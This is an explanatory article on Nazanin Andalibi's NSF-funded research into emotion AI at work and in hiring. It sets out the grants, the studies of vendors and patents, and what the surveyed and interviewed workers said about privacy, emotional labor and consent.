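# Nazanin Andalibi's NSF CAREER project on emotion AI

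## What the grant funds and what came before it

Emotion AI, also called emotion recognition, is software whose makers claim it can infer people's emotions, moods or related inner states from data such as faces, voices, text or body signals. Some employers use it to monitor staff or assess job applicants. Nazanin Andalibi, who teaches at the University of Michigan School of Information, studies how the technology affects the people it analyzes. In February 2023 the university announced that she had won a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) five-year grant for early-career faculty. Her project is titled "Emotion Artificial Intelligence in the Future of Work: A Privacy and Relational Ethics Lens" (award number 2236674).

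The University of Michigan announced the five-year grant on 22 February 2023 (Hindi, 2023, *Nazanin Andalibi receives prestigious NSF CAREER award*). It is worth $649,124, according to the School of Information's faculty page *Nazanin Andalibi*. Hindi described the project's subject as the ethics of emotion AI in workplaces and hiring interviews, especially for marginalized workers and job seekers, who run a greater risk of harm. Andalibi told her that scholars had already criticized the technology over validity, accuracy, bias and privacy, but that companies kept patenting, developing and using it "without adequate regulation or public input". She hoped the project would challenge this. Andalibi therefore already had a position on emotion AI when she received the grant, which is relevant to reading the project's results.

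Hindi gave no start date, research questions or methods. The group's earlier papers are a better guide to how the work proceeds, and they define its terms.

### Emotion AI and its data subjects

Emotion AI grew out of affective computing, a field that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard conceived in 1995 to improve how people interact with machines that can recognize emotion. According to *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), most systems sort a person's bodily expressions into a few basic categories. These categories come from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people in every culture express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in the same way. Other psychologists dispute this theory. Andalibi defines emotion AI more broadly, and in the abstract of a talk, *Emotion AI in the Future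 of Work*, she included software that purportedly infers mental health status.

In *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), an interview study of 15 US workers, a customer service representative described software her employer used to monitor her calls with customers. It inferred from the calls that she was "not perky enough" and sent her a prompt to smile more, which she called a whisper. Other participants who knew of emotion AI at their workplace said they could not see what the software had inferred about them or what their employer might do with it later. The representative's story is one worker's account, not a technical record of the product, but similar products are on the market. Andalibi's essay for the computing magazine Interactions, *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), cites CallFinder, which analyzes the emotions of both customers and agents during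 calls.

The representative had to sound cheerful even before software monitored her. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this kind of effort emotional labor, which means managing one's feelings and how one shows them to meet the demands of a job. The software then checked continuously whether she was doing it.

Andalibi's group uses the term "data subject" for a person whose data an emotion AI system uses and whom its inferences may affect. Examples include a caller whose mood is inferred from a recorded call and a job applicant who records a video interview for automated scoring. In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) distinguish between the input data a system uses and the output data it produces. In the caller's case, the recording is input data and the inference about the caller's mood is output data. A company can protect the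 recording well while sharing the inference freely.

### Privacy and relational ethics

That distinction largely explains the use of "privacy" in the project's title. Roemmich and colleagues found that their interviews fitted several established theories of privacy. The psychologist Irwin Altman describes privacy as a continuing effort to regulate one's boundaries with other people, and someone lacks it when she has less than she wants. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio holds that people regard private information as their own and expect others who know it to follow certain rules. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether information is shared properly depends on the norms of the setting, so a fact may pass properly from patient to doctor but improperly from worker to manager.

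All of these apply to the call center. The representative accepts that a supervisor may hear her voice, but she has not agreed to let a machine infer her feelings from it and pass on the result. Roemmich and colleagues introduced the term "emotional privacy" for privacy over one's own emotions, and argued that people should have a right to it. On this view, the inference itself is an intrusion, even if it is flattering and never leaked. One teacher in the study objected even to an employer learning that she was happy in her job.

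Relational ethics, the other lens in the title, comes from the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. It judges a technology first by what it does to the people most affected and most marginalized. Birhane starts with these people partly because they are well placed to notice harms that the technology's designers and buyers miss. The approach is also wary of techno-solutionism, or treating a social or organizational problem as one that a technology can fix.

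The lens affects how a study chooses its participants. Corvite and colleagues began with a sample of 300 US adults that matched the national population in sex, age and race or ethnicity. They then recruited a separate pool of 455 people, made up of people of color, people of underrepresented genders and people with mental illness, and drew 109 of them at random. Their analysis covers 395 people, slightly fewer than the two groups combined. This design brings out worries that the majority's answers might obscure in a representative sample. Because it deliberately overrepresents people with more to fear, percentages of all 395 participants are not estimates for the country.

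### The exploratory grant of 2020

In 2020, before the CAREER award, Andalibi received an NSF EAGER grant for work on the same subject (award number 2020872). EAGER grants are smaller and fund exploratory work. The University of Michigan announced the grant under the title "Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies". Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a total of $239,054 and a budget period from 1 May 2020 to 30 April 2022. That comes to about $120,000 a year, compared with about $130,000 a year for the CAREER award, so the later grant funded her group for longer but with only slightly more money per year.

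According to the abstract of the EAGER grant, the researchers would analyze patents and other documents to learn how technologists describe the purpose of emotion recognition. They would also study social media users through interviews, focus groups and vignettes, which are short hypothetical scenarios that participants judge. They planned to produce a framework of guidelines for checking whether emotion recognition systems fit people's values, needs and concerns. The abstract assumed that these systems "can prioritize the privacy and preferences of the humans they impact". In 2023, Roemmich and colleagues were more critical. They listed technical and legal safeguards but concluded that neither can remove many of the harms, and they recommended that organizations consider refusing the technology outright.

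The social media studies help explain the change. For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 adult US social media users. Participants saw emotions as intimate and complex, and thought they could give clues to people's behavior and be used to manipulate them. Many found automated recognition invasive and frightening, and associated it with losing control over their lives. Andalibi and Buss sorted the risks into individual and societal ones, and argued that the law and the industry should treat emotion data as sensitive. The study identifies kinds of worry, but 13 interviews are too few to show how common each one is.

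In a 2022 follow-up, Gabriel Grill and Andalibi asked social media users about accuracy and transparency, which engineers most often promise to improve. The participants found accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency. They preferred platforms that left their feelings private or ambiguous. Some assumed that current systems must be accurate, others wanted ways to contest the results, and a few rejected emotion AI altogether because emotions depend on relationships and situations. If these reactions are widespread, a better model would not reduce the objections and might strengthen them. The group later based much of its argument about the workplace on the same point.

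The project soon expanded beyond social media. Andalibi's poster for the EAGER project, *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, listed among its results a survey of emotion AI in "high stakes contexts (workplace, healthcare)" and an analysis of the values built into hiring services. Kat Roemmich led the hiring analysis, which examined public information from 229 vendors. Such information shows what vendors offer and promise, but it is weaker evidence of how many employers have bought their products, though Hindi cited Roemmich's pilot work with Andalibi as showing that companies increasingly use emotion AI for critical hiring decisions.

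### Which grant paid for which paper

The best-known workplace studies list the earlier EAGER award in their acknowledgments. Readers can easily mistake them for the CAREER project's first results because they appeared in April 2023, two months after the CAREER announcement. Roemmich and colleagues conducted their interviews between June and October 2021, during the EAGER budget period, and also had a research grant from the university's Rackham Graduate School.

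| Work | Year | Lead author | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* | 2020 | Andalibi | EAGER, 2020872 |
| Corvite and colleagues, survey on emotion AI at work | 2023 | Corvite and Roemmich, equally | EAGER, 2020872 |
| Roemmich and colleagues, interviews with workers | 2023 | Roemmich | EAGER, 2020872, and Rackham |
| Interactions essay | 2025 | Andalibi | CAREER, 2236674 |
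| *Distinguishing Emotion AI* | 2025 | Not named in NSF's record | CAREER, 2236674 |

NSF's public repository lists the 2020 paper under the EAGER grant, but the paper is in the proceedings of a conference planned for April 2020, and the grant's budget period began on 1 May. The 13 interviews must have taken place before then. A repository listing shows that the researchers connected a paper with an award, but it doesn't prove that the award paid for the data. *Distinguishing Emotion AI* is linked to the CAREER award by the same kind of listing, though its dates are consistent with the award's.

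A later publication date doesn't establish a paper's funding source either. In 2024, Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues published a paper on emotion AI in mental healthcare that analyzes open-ended answers from 395 US adults. The workplace paper has the same number of respondents and describes its data as part of a broader survey on attitudes to emotion AI. Both papers probably draw on the same round of data collection, which would have ended before the CAREER award produced any work.

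The two works that carry the CAREER number are the Interactions essay and *Distinguishing Emotion AI*. The essay reviews research and argues for regulation. Andalibi co-wrote six of the nine works it cites, including the workplace survey and the 2020 interviews, so here the grant supported a synthesis of older findings. *Distinguishing Emotion AI* builds on this research by examining how people's views vary with the type of input data, who receives the inferences and the identity of the person judging. The CAREER project thus extended a line of research that already had its concepts, its main arguments and much of its evidence.

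### From work and hiring to "high-stakes contexts"

Descriptions of the project have widened since 2023. Hindi named the workplace and hiring interviews, although Andalibi already said she hoped to have an effect "within and beyond these contexts". According to the author's note to the March 2025 essay, the project examines the "ethical, privacy, and justice implications" of emotion AI in "high-impact contexts". Her faculty page uses the phrase "high stakes contexts". Neither text mentions work, but both are biographical notes and do not establish that NSF approved a change of scope.

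The wider wording matches what the group was publishing. A university news report of April 2025, *Feeling unheard*, describes a survey in which Andalibi's team asked nearly 600 people about eleven settings, from border control to children's toys. The wording also matches the EAGER poster, which covered both healthcare and the workplace. The 2023 title's exclusive focus on jobs therefore looks like the exception.

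### Students and collaborators

Graduate students did much of this work. Before starting her doctorate, Roemmich worked in human resources as a generalist and then a business analyst, so she had inside knowledge of the departments that buy such software. She led the interview study and coded the interviews line by line, meeting the other researchers weekly to refine the themes. She and Shanley Corvite were joint first authors of the survey paper, which won a best paper award at the 2023 conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Tillie Rosenberg was a co-author, and Serena Fan, an undergraduate, helped develop the first codebook. Roemmich completed her dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (2025), under Florian Schaub, her co-author on the interview study.

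Other researchers extended the work to new settings. Cassidy Pyle was lead author of a 2024 study of job seekers who had been through interviews that used emotion AI. Nadia Karizat, a doctoral student whom Andalibi advised, worked on mental health. A project page, *Emotion Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Applications*, lists the 2024 analysis of patent applications that she wrote with Alexandra Vinson, Shobita Parthasarathy and Andalibi. Shreya Chowdhary and Alexis Shore Ingber worked with Andalibi on the 2025 review of technical privacy protections.

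When she received the award, Andalibi described her doctoral students as part of the team that would carry out the project. She emphasized the recognition as much as the money. She told Hindi that critical work in computing "can be challenging" and that she was thankful for "this signal from the broader scholarly community".

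## The case for emotion AI at work and the case against it

The critical work that Andalibi described to Hindi responds to the case for emotion AI at work, which engineers, companies and inventors have made for years. Their case starts from a real weakness in the ways employers find out how their staff are doing.

### What proponents promise

Employers usually survey workers to learn about their well-being. But people fill in surveys carelessly or misremember how they felt, and many never reply. Asking short questions throughout the day reduces the memory problem but interrupts work. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) give these problems as reasons researchers turned to passive sensing, which collects data from phones, wearables or computers without asking the person to do anything.

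Sensors might also detect distress earlier. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 39 workers at a Japanese company who wore wrist sensors for 30 days. A model used each day's skin temperature, skin conductance and movement to forecast how stressed the wearer would feel the next day, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its forecasts were off by about 13 points on average. How good that is depends on how much people's scores vary from day to day, but a usable forecast would let someone act before the strain became serious.

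Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), most of them at KAIST in South Korea, make a recent version of the argument. They expect AI to help with stress, anxiety, poor sleep and mood changes, and they focus on how it could help people regulate their own emotions. This version is the most favorable to workers, because a tool can help someone calm down without her manager learning that she was upset.

The safety argument is simpler. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) found patent applications for software designed to detect when drivers are sleepy and wake them. Drowsiness is a bodily state with immediate dangers, so the case for detecting it doesn't depend on any theory of emotion.

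Proponents of emotion AI in hiring can point out that interviewers already judge candidates by feeling. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, cite research in which employers described the interviewer's own emotional experience as the most important factor in evaluating a candidate. Anxious and introverted people tend to do badly in interviews. Proponents can argue that software would at least be consistent, since it would score everyone by the same rules.

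The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended emotion AI while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, calling most of the criticism "largely misguided" and saying that critics overlooked the benefits. Vendors also promise privacy. In a promotional article titled *Rosalind Picard*, MorphCast offers to reduce workplace stress with an architecture that it says eliminates any risk of unauthorized exposure of sensitive data. This design may protect the input data but not necessarily the output.

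Evidence that workers benefit is weaker. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which wearables in corporate wellness programs improved employees' health and well-being. But the programs they describe use games, recommendations and rewards to get people moving, which is different from inferring their emotions.

### What 229 vendors offer employers

Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues studied which problems hiring vendors claim to solve. They first searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, for terms such as "emotion recognition", but the search missed companies they already knew about. Retorio, which sells software for video interviews, was listed there under "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", and described its product on its website as "behavioral analytics AI". A job applicant who looks up such a product may not learn that it assesses emotion.

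The researchers then collected all 3,195 vendors listed under human resources terms on Crunchbase and three software review sites. Between May and July 2021, four of the researchers read the vendors' English-language websites. They kept the 229 vendors that marketed their products for hiring decisions and referred to inferring candidates' emotions or related states.

Roemmich first coded a random subset of the material. Three researchers then labeled the claims line by line, in the vendors' own words, and met weekly to group the labels into themes. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, because they regarded interpretation as part of the method. Another team might therefore sort the same claims differently.

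The products take in video interviews, voices, written text or game results and produce scores or profiles of personality, engagement, "soft skills" and cultural fit. The researchers found that vendors claimed to solve three problems, and that each claim rested on a belief about what technology can and should do.

| Claimed problem | What vendors promise | Corporate ideals they appeal to | Underlying belief |
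|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate hiring | Objective, unbiased and intelligent decisions | Data-driven decisions, continuous improvement | Techno-omnipresence: software should reach everywhere, including inner feelings |
| Poor fit | Candidates whose values and character match the company's | Precision, loyalty | Techno-omnipotence: software should decide who fits |
| Inauthentic candidates | The true person behind the performance | Stability | Techno-omniscience: software can know completely who someone is |

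Vendors' claims of objectivity rest mostly on consistency. HiredScore, for example, grades candidates from A to D and promises to evaluate all candidates for a job the same way. But Eightfold offers to configure its product to each customer's requirements, and the researchers argue that applying one employer's preferences to every applicant amounts to "subjective hiring at scale". Vendors who promised freedom from bias reasoned that a machine lacks a human interviewer's prejudices, and they generally didn't claim to have corrected their models.

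The researchers use the term "affective value" for the worth a system assigns to a candidate's emotional expression. In an ordinary interview, both sides can read each other's emotions, and a candidate who notices the interviewer's enthusiasm may ask for a higher salary. Automated scoring gives such information only to the employer.

The researchers chose the theological labels themselves, but some vendors used similar language unprompted. QPage, which sells automated interviews, wrote that choosing the right talent is "well beyond ordinary comprehension" and should be left to software. The researchers' category is also broad. It includes products that track staff morale through sentiment analysis, and they acknowledge that some of the 229 may not use emotion AI at all.

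### What 86 patent applications describe

Patent applicants have to explain how an invention works and why it is useful, so applications contain more technical detail than sales pages. In December 2020 Boyd and Andalibi searched a patent database for US patent applications in computing whose abstracts mentioned emotion, mood, mental health or similar terms. They found 1,163 and removed 284 that didn't infer emotion automatically. Of the remaining 879, they kept the 86 that discussed use on workers or job applicants, even if only as an example. IBM had filed 16 of them. Boyd coded the texts for input data, training data, outputs and actions, and met Andalibi weekly to refine the codes. Their paper acknowledges the EAGER grant.

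About 40 of the applications use text, 37 use speech and 25 use images of faces. Others use heart rate, posture or keystrokes, and one applicant's list of possible data includes family information, criminal history and the weather. In 41 cases the applicants didn't describe their training data.

Emotions are the most common output, in 52 applications. Other outputs include states such as drowsiness and concentration, and scores for qualities such as empathy. Some systems detect only anger or other negative emotions, so an agent who sympathizes with a frustrated customer might get a lower score for doing her job well. Most applicants treated their data as a direct sign of what a person feels, and several promised to detect feelings that people hide. Only six included a probability or a measure of confidence.

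In The Conversation's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, Andalibi listed support for employees' well-being among the benefits that applicants claimed. The proposed actions are more mixed. In 36 applications, the system produces a report or visualization, and in 24 it gives recommendations to the monitored person. In 19, the applicants expected employers to use the output in performance evaluations. Altogether, 23 describe actions that could directly affect someone's employment, and one of these mentions "laying-off underperforming employees". Another applicant proposed alerting the police, medical personnel or therapists if the software inferred a mood such as "suicidal" or "murderous".

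Even a sensible feature can hurt the workers it measures. One patent application describes routing calls by agents' skills. Boyd and Andalibi point out that an agent who handles angry callers well would then get more of them, which could burn out the best staff.

In her Interactions essay, Andalibi wrote that the two document studies together paint "a rosy picture" of the technology. That description fits the vendors' websites better than the patents, some of which openly describe uses in dismissal and policing. Both kinds of document record intentions, so neither study can show what employers do with the technology or how workers fare. Vendors also have reason to exaggerate, and patent applicants write broad claims to keep competitors out. Boyd and Andalibi call their approach ethical speculation, which means imagining a technology's harms early enough to prevent them.

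### Andalibi's argument

Andalibi was recently a scholar-in-residence at Digital Futures, a Stockholm research center that KTH Royal Institute of Technology helped establish. In the center's interview with her, *Exploring Emotion AI and Justice*, she named four recurring concerns that together form an argument.

Andalibi first questions whether emotion AI measures emotion. It relies on the assumption that a face or voice reliably reveals a feeling, but people's expressions depend on context and culture, and people often control theirs deliberately. An employer who trusts the output may therefore act on a false conclusion about how a worker feels.

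Her next concern, techno-solutionism, applies even if the output is accurate. In the Interactions essay, she agrees that worker well-being is an important problem but attributes it to structural conditions. Software may show a manager that call center staff are stressed, but it doesn't fix understaffing. Andalibi also argues that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve.

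The third concern is surveillance. Emotion AI extends monitoring into intimate matters, often without meaningful consent, and shifts what Andalibi calls "interpretive authority" from individuals to institutions. Normally a worker is the authority on how she feels. But if she says she is fine and the software classifies her as angry, her manager, who may also set her pay, decides which to believe.

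People who know that software is judging their emotions may feel pressure to perform acceptable ones, which is a form of emotional labor. Andalibi expects this to weigh most on those who already face such demands, including women and disabled people. Boyd and Andalibi argue that a monitored worker has to meet the standards of both her supervisor and the software, and that any difference between the two means extra work. The larger the software's errors, the larger that difference can be. They cite research in which facial analysis software misread people with darker skin as angry more often, so workers with darker skin would have to try hardest to look calm.

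Better accuracy would narrow that gap but could create another burden. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which a worker changes only her expression, from deep acting, in which she tries to change the feeling. Software that could detect the feeling behind an expression would make surface acting useless. Boyd and Andalibi give the example of an employee who is annoyed with her boss, hides it and does her job. Revealing her annoyance can damage a relationship that her politeness had protected.

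Proponents can reply that much of this depends on who receives the results, and that a tool that reports only to the worker avoids the worst of it. Boyd and Andalibi doubt that such controls would last at work, because supervisors can override them and workers may share their data to show that they have nothing to hide. They concede that a record of emotional labor could help workers demand pay for it, but they think this is unlikely unless workers organize around the demand.

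Andalibi is developing the argument in a book, which she told Digital Futures she was still writing. It will examine the politics of systems that claim to infer or predict human affect, and consider alternatives. She thinks the subject is urgent because affective sensing is spreading, along with generative AI, into everyday platforms and decision-making.

### Can software infer a feeling?

The scientific objection to reading emotions from faces draws heavily on a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) summarizes the review as finding no one-to-one correspondence between facial movements and emotions. An angry person may not scowl, and a person who scowls may be concentrating. In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), Barrett still emphasizes that context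 is important.

Her objection doesn't rule out that faces carry some information, and engineers have looked for more of it elsewhere. In *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)*, DeGeurin (2025) reported on a stretchy wearable from Penn State University that analyzes small physical changes to predict how a person feels. The device may detect feelings that don't show on the face, but the signals are still ambiguous, since a racing heart can accompany fear or excitement. It also takes away the wearer's ability to keep a feeling private.

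It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. Boyd and Andalibi cite a speech system that scored between 72% and 86% on three benchmarks. People usually label the emotions in such tests, so a perfect score would mean only that the software matched the labelers' judgments. The workplace studies that Nepal and colleagues review mostly use workers' own reports, which are a better standard, but the results are weaker. One model classified nurses' anxiety as high or low with about 58% accuracy. The researchers split the scores at the median, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Another model, based on data from only 10 construction workers, sorted stress into three levels with about 73% accuracy, using the hormone cortisol as its standard.

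These results date from 2022 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but the problem of which standard to use remains. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), published in Research Communities by Springer Nature, Ryan Sangbaek Kim compared ways of measuring emotion across 351,734 written narratives and reported that the conclusions held only partly when the measure changed. Two products could therefore give different readings of the same employee's messages even if both were working properly.

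Some developers now acknowledge such limits. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (2026), a paper on combining facial images with electrical signals from muscles, warns that these systems can have cultural, demographic and individual biases. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes a system, tested mostly on text, that declines to make a prediction when the risk of error is too high. Its statistical guarantee limits the average loss across whole dialogues, but not the error rate among the predictions it makes. A worker whose employer's software had flagged her as angry would want to know that error rate.

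### Where the two sides part

Proponents and critics of emotion AI at work disagree about whether it benefits workers. Kawakami and colleagues showed storyboards of well-being sensors to 33 people who govern organizations, build AI or would be subject to it. Participants feared that employers would repurpose the tools against workers' interests, and they disagreed about what "well-being" should mean. Their fears are predictions, but the proponents' evidence is also indirect because, as Kawakami and colleagues note, researchers have tested the measurements mainly in studies, away from the incentives of a real workplace.

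People also disagree about whether better accuracy would remove the harms. Better accuracy plainly helps when the system monitors a driver for sleepiness, but Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms at work would persist even without error or bias.

The last question is whether regulation is enough. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* recommends telling people they are being monitored and having humans review high-stakes predictions, while Boyd and Andalibi urge designers to consider not building such systems for workplaces at all. The EU has banned emotion inference at work, except for medical or safety reasons. But according to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), the European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the ban. Text was the most common input in the patent applications, and HireVue, a hiring vendor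 that dropped facial analysis after public criticism, was still drawing inferences from candidates' speech and text in 2021.

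## What workers and job seekers say

Sales pages and patent applications for emotion AI leave out the views of the people whose emotions it analyzes. Andalibi's group surveyed US adults and interviewed workers and job seekers about the technology. Most participants in the survey and the worker interviews had not knowingly had it used on them at work, so much of what they described is what they expected to happen.

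### What 395 adults expected

Corvite and colleagues recruited survey participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research volunteers. After removing duplicate and insincere answers, they had 289 people from the representative sample and 106 from the additional sample of marginalized groups. Each participant first rated how comfortable they were with 28 vignettes. In every vignette, an employer used a computer program to detect the participant's emotions, either from speech and writing or from facial expressions. The researchers paired each kind of data with the same 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, alerting the employer when staff need support, and assessing performance.

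Their paper analyzes what participants wrote in their own words after giving their ratings, but not the ratings themselves. The answers covered benefits, risks and the parts of their identity that had shaped their comfort. Two coders labeled most of the answers after testing their agreement on a subset of 20. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.85 for concerns and 0.735 for benefits. The average passed the researchers' threshold of 0.75, but the benefits score did not, so the percentages for benefits are slightly less reliable.

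| What participants wrote | Share of the 395 |
|---|---|
| They would lose privacy | 50.9% |
| Employers would believe false inferences | 36% |
| Employers would make unjust decisions, such as firing people or denying promotions | 33.4% |
| They saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |
| Employers could support their health, or they would understand it better | 30.6% |
| The software could diagnose a health condition earlier | 15.9% |
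| The software would be biased against marginalized groups | 15.9% |
| Employers could manage performance better, for example by noticing overwork | 15.4% |
| The workplace could be safer | 10.9% |
| Decisions could be less biased | 3% |

Some participants had both hopes and fears. One woman with an old felony conviction thought the software might oblige her employer to give her support she needed, but worried that it would wrongly mark people like her as dangerous. Many hopes came with a caveat. For example, a participant with a mental health condition saw a benefit "if employers are fair and understanding".

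The researchers did not ask people what they would do if their employer adopted emotion AI, but 7.6% wrote that they would change how they behaved or felt, and 3.5%, about 14 people, wrote that they would refuse, for instance by quitting. These figures count only people who raised the subject themselves, so they don't estimate how many would adapt or refuse. One disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" (acting in ways that other people consider normal), even when alone in the office.

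### Did marginalized participants see less benefit?

Corvite and colleagues report that 71.7% of the participants who saw no benefit (roughly 91 of 127) had a marginalized identity. Marginalized participants were more likely than others to see no benefit only if they made up less than 71.7% of the whole sample.

If 60% of all participants (237 people) were marginalized, then 38% of marginalized participants saw no benefit, compared with 23% of the others. If 80% (316 people) were marginalized, the result reverses, with 29% of marginalized participants seeing no benefit, compared with 46% of the others. At 71.7%, the two rates would be equal.

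The paper doesn't give the share of all participants who had a marginalized identity, but it must be substantial, since the researchers chose all 106 people in the additional sample for having one. The other results don't suggest greater skepticism among marginalized participants either. Of the participants who expected support for their health, 82.6% had a marginalized identity, as did 79.4% of those who expected earlier diagnosis. Both figures are higher than the share among participants who saw no benefit.

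Privacy loss seems to be an exception, because the paper reports that only 36.7% of the people who raised it were marginalized. This may be a calculation error that used all 395 participants as the denominator instead of the roughly 201 who raised privacy. No whole number out of 201 comes to 36.7%, but 145 out of 395 does, and 145 out of 201 would be 72%, close to the figures for other concerns.

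The definition of "marginalized" also varies. Corvite and colleagues generally use it for people of color, gender minorities and people who have or have had a mental illness. In one passage about participants who saw no benefit, they add women, which could considerably raise the share counted as marginalized. Their demographic table doesn't clarify the effect, because it lists 202 women and 364 men among 395 people. Participants could select more than one gender, but probably not so many did.

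The researchers say that comparing groups was outside the paper's scope. Roemmich compared vignette ratings by race, gender, mental health status and education in her dissertation. She also found that workers and patients preferred software that analyzes speech or text to software that analyzes faces, though they rated both low.

### How emotional labor protects privacy

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employer used emotion AI. The other nine imagined that monitoring they already experienced, such as security cameras, could also be used to infer their feelings. The researchers recruited workers who knew of employer monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only people worried about emotion AI. They asked about privacy last, and only if the participant hadn't mentioned it.

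A social worker did not mind surveys that asked how she felt, because she could decide what to answer, but she objected to software that would infer her feelings from her writing or her body's responses. Emotional privacy, as Roemmich and colleagues use the term, therefore involves secrecy as well as control over whether, and how much, other people learn about what a person feels.

Emotional labor gives workers some of this control. A worker who smiles at a rude customer does what her job demands, but she also keeps her anger to herself. Hochschild described these hidden feelings as an "inner jewel" that even a very controlling employer can't see. Emotion AI threatens this control because its makers claim it can infer the feeling behind the smile.

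One teacher's employer analyzed her voice and face during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know, so she lowered her voice and controlled her expression. An immigration officer's workplace didn't use emotion AI, as far as he knew, but he feared that it would expose officers who silently disagreed with changes at their agency, and that they could lose their jobs.

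The teacher's tactic helps only if she can fool the software, and even then she has to do more emotional labor to protect herself. If she can't fool it, her employer learns what she was hiding. The software may also misread her, and her employer may act on the false result.

Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotion AI harms workers whether or not it works, because workers who believe it can read their feelings will change how they behave. The argument is convincing for stress and self-censorship. It is less convincing for the claim that the software intrudes on a person's inner life, since a false inference doesn't expose a feeling, though it does take away the worker's say over what her employer believes about her.

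### The harms workers described

The researchers sorted most of the harms using a list that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove had written without AI in mind. Some examples are stronger evidence than others, because some workers described their own experience, some a colleague's, and some only what they feared.

| Privacy harm | Example from the interviews | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
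| Psychological | A call center worker worried constantly while software analyzed his webcam recordings | Own experience |
| Autonomy | A teacher's employer told staff how they should feel about their lesson plans | Own experience |
| Physical | A customer service representative said the monitoring drained her energy | Own experience |
| Economic | Managers doubted a worker's ability after data that included emotion tracking suggested dissatisfaction | Colleague's experience |
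| Reputational | A factory team lead whose face looks stern feared that software would think she was upset | Expectation |
| Relationship | A healthcare aide and her colleagues wondered why their employer didn't trust them | Own experience |
| Discrimination | A pregnant worker felt forced to tell her employer about her pregnancy | Colleague's experience |

The same healthcare aide told the researchers about the pregnant worker, a colleague who had negative emotions related to a pregnancy she had not yet disclosed. When their employer raised concerns about her mood and lack of warmth toward patients, the colleague felt she had to explain. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. A supervisor might have noticed her mood without software, and the researchers heard the story only from the aide, so it is hard to tell how much emotion AI contributed. But in the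 aide's account, the software did not make a technical error, because her colleague did feel bad.

A manager in the study described a similar use. She recalled firing a woman without cause and thought emotion AI could supply "concrete data" to "build a case" against an employee in such a situation. She had not knowingly used the technology, but her answer shows that workers' fears about employers' intentions have some basis.

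Roemmich and colleagues also found three harms from emotional labor that they thought the list didn't fully capture. Emotion AI can make the labor more exhausting. The social worker expected to have to manage her reactions for the software while trying to pay attention to her clients. Another participant feared that constantly suppressing herself would stop her from being her full self.

The burden can also be unequal. The customer service representative whose software prompted her to smile more is a Black woman. Some of her customers were racist, and a few refused her help when they realized who she was. She had to stay upbeat with them too, and told the researchers how hard this was "when your insides are crying". The healthcare aide, also a Black woman, described similar encounters with patients. Both said they answered prejudice with good service partly to change people's minds, which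 was extra work their white colleagues didn't have to do.

Finally, monitoring can discourage workers from having feelings as well as showing them. The teacher was used to hiding her annoyance when teenagers insulted her. Under emotion AI, she felt she was not allowed to be annoyed at all, because a bad day could lead to an investigation. The researchers consider a limit on what a worker lets herself feel more serious than a limit on her behavior.

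### Can workers consent?

Of the six workers who knew about emotion AI at their workplace, only the call center worker said his employer had asked for consent. He said that everyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign the form, and that a coworker who didn't had to leave. A participant in Corvite and colleagues' survey likewise called employees' consent "largely illusory", because employers already have so much control over them.

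A signature under these conditions shows that the worker knew about the monitoring, but not that she agreed to it freely. To choose freely, she would at least have to be able to refuse and keep her job. Corvite and colleagues add that quitting or declining a job offer is a privilege many workers don't have. A worker who doesn't know that her employer uses emotion AI can't refuse it.

### Job seekers

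Applicants have even less bargaining power than employees. For *U.S. Job-Seekers' Organizational Justice Perceptions of Emotion AI-Enabled Asynchronous Interviews* (2024), Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi interviewed 14 people who had been through such interviews. In an asynchronous interview, the applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Organizational justice is the study of how fair people think an organization's decisions and decision-making are.

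Andalibi summarized the findings in her Interactions essay. Participants thought that inaccurate or discriminatory inferences could make both the process and its outcome unfair. For example, a system might mark women down for not smiling more. Participants also worried that companies would sell, share or leak the inferences, and they disliked having to display emotions that felt unnatural in the hope of a better score. They appreciated only the convenience of recording answers remotely in their own time, which Andalibi points out doesn't require AI.

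These participants had more direct experience than most of the survey respondents, but applicants rarely learn how software scored them or why they were rejected, so although they can describe how the interview felt, they can only guess whether they were rejected because of an inference the software made.

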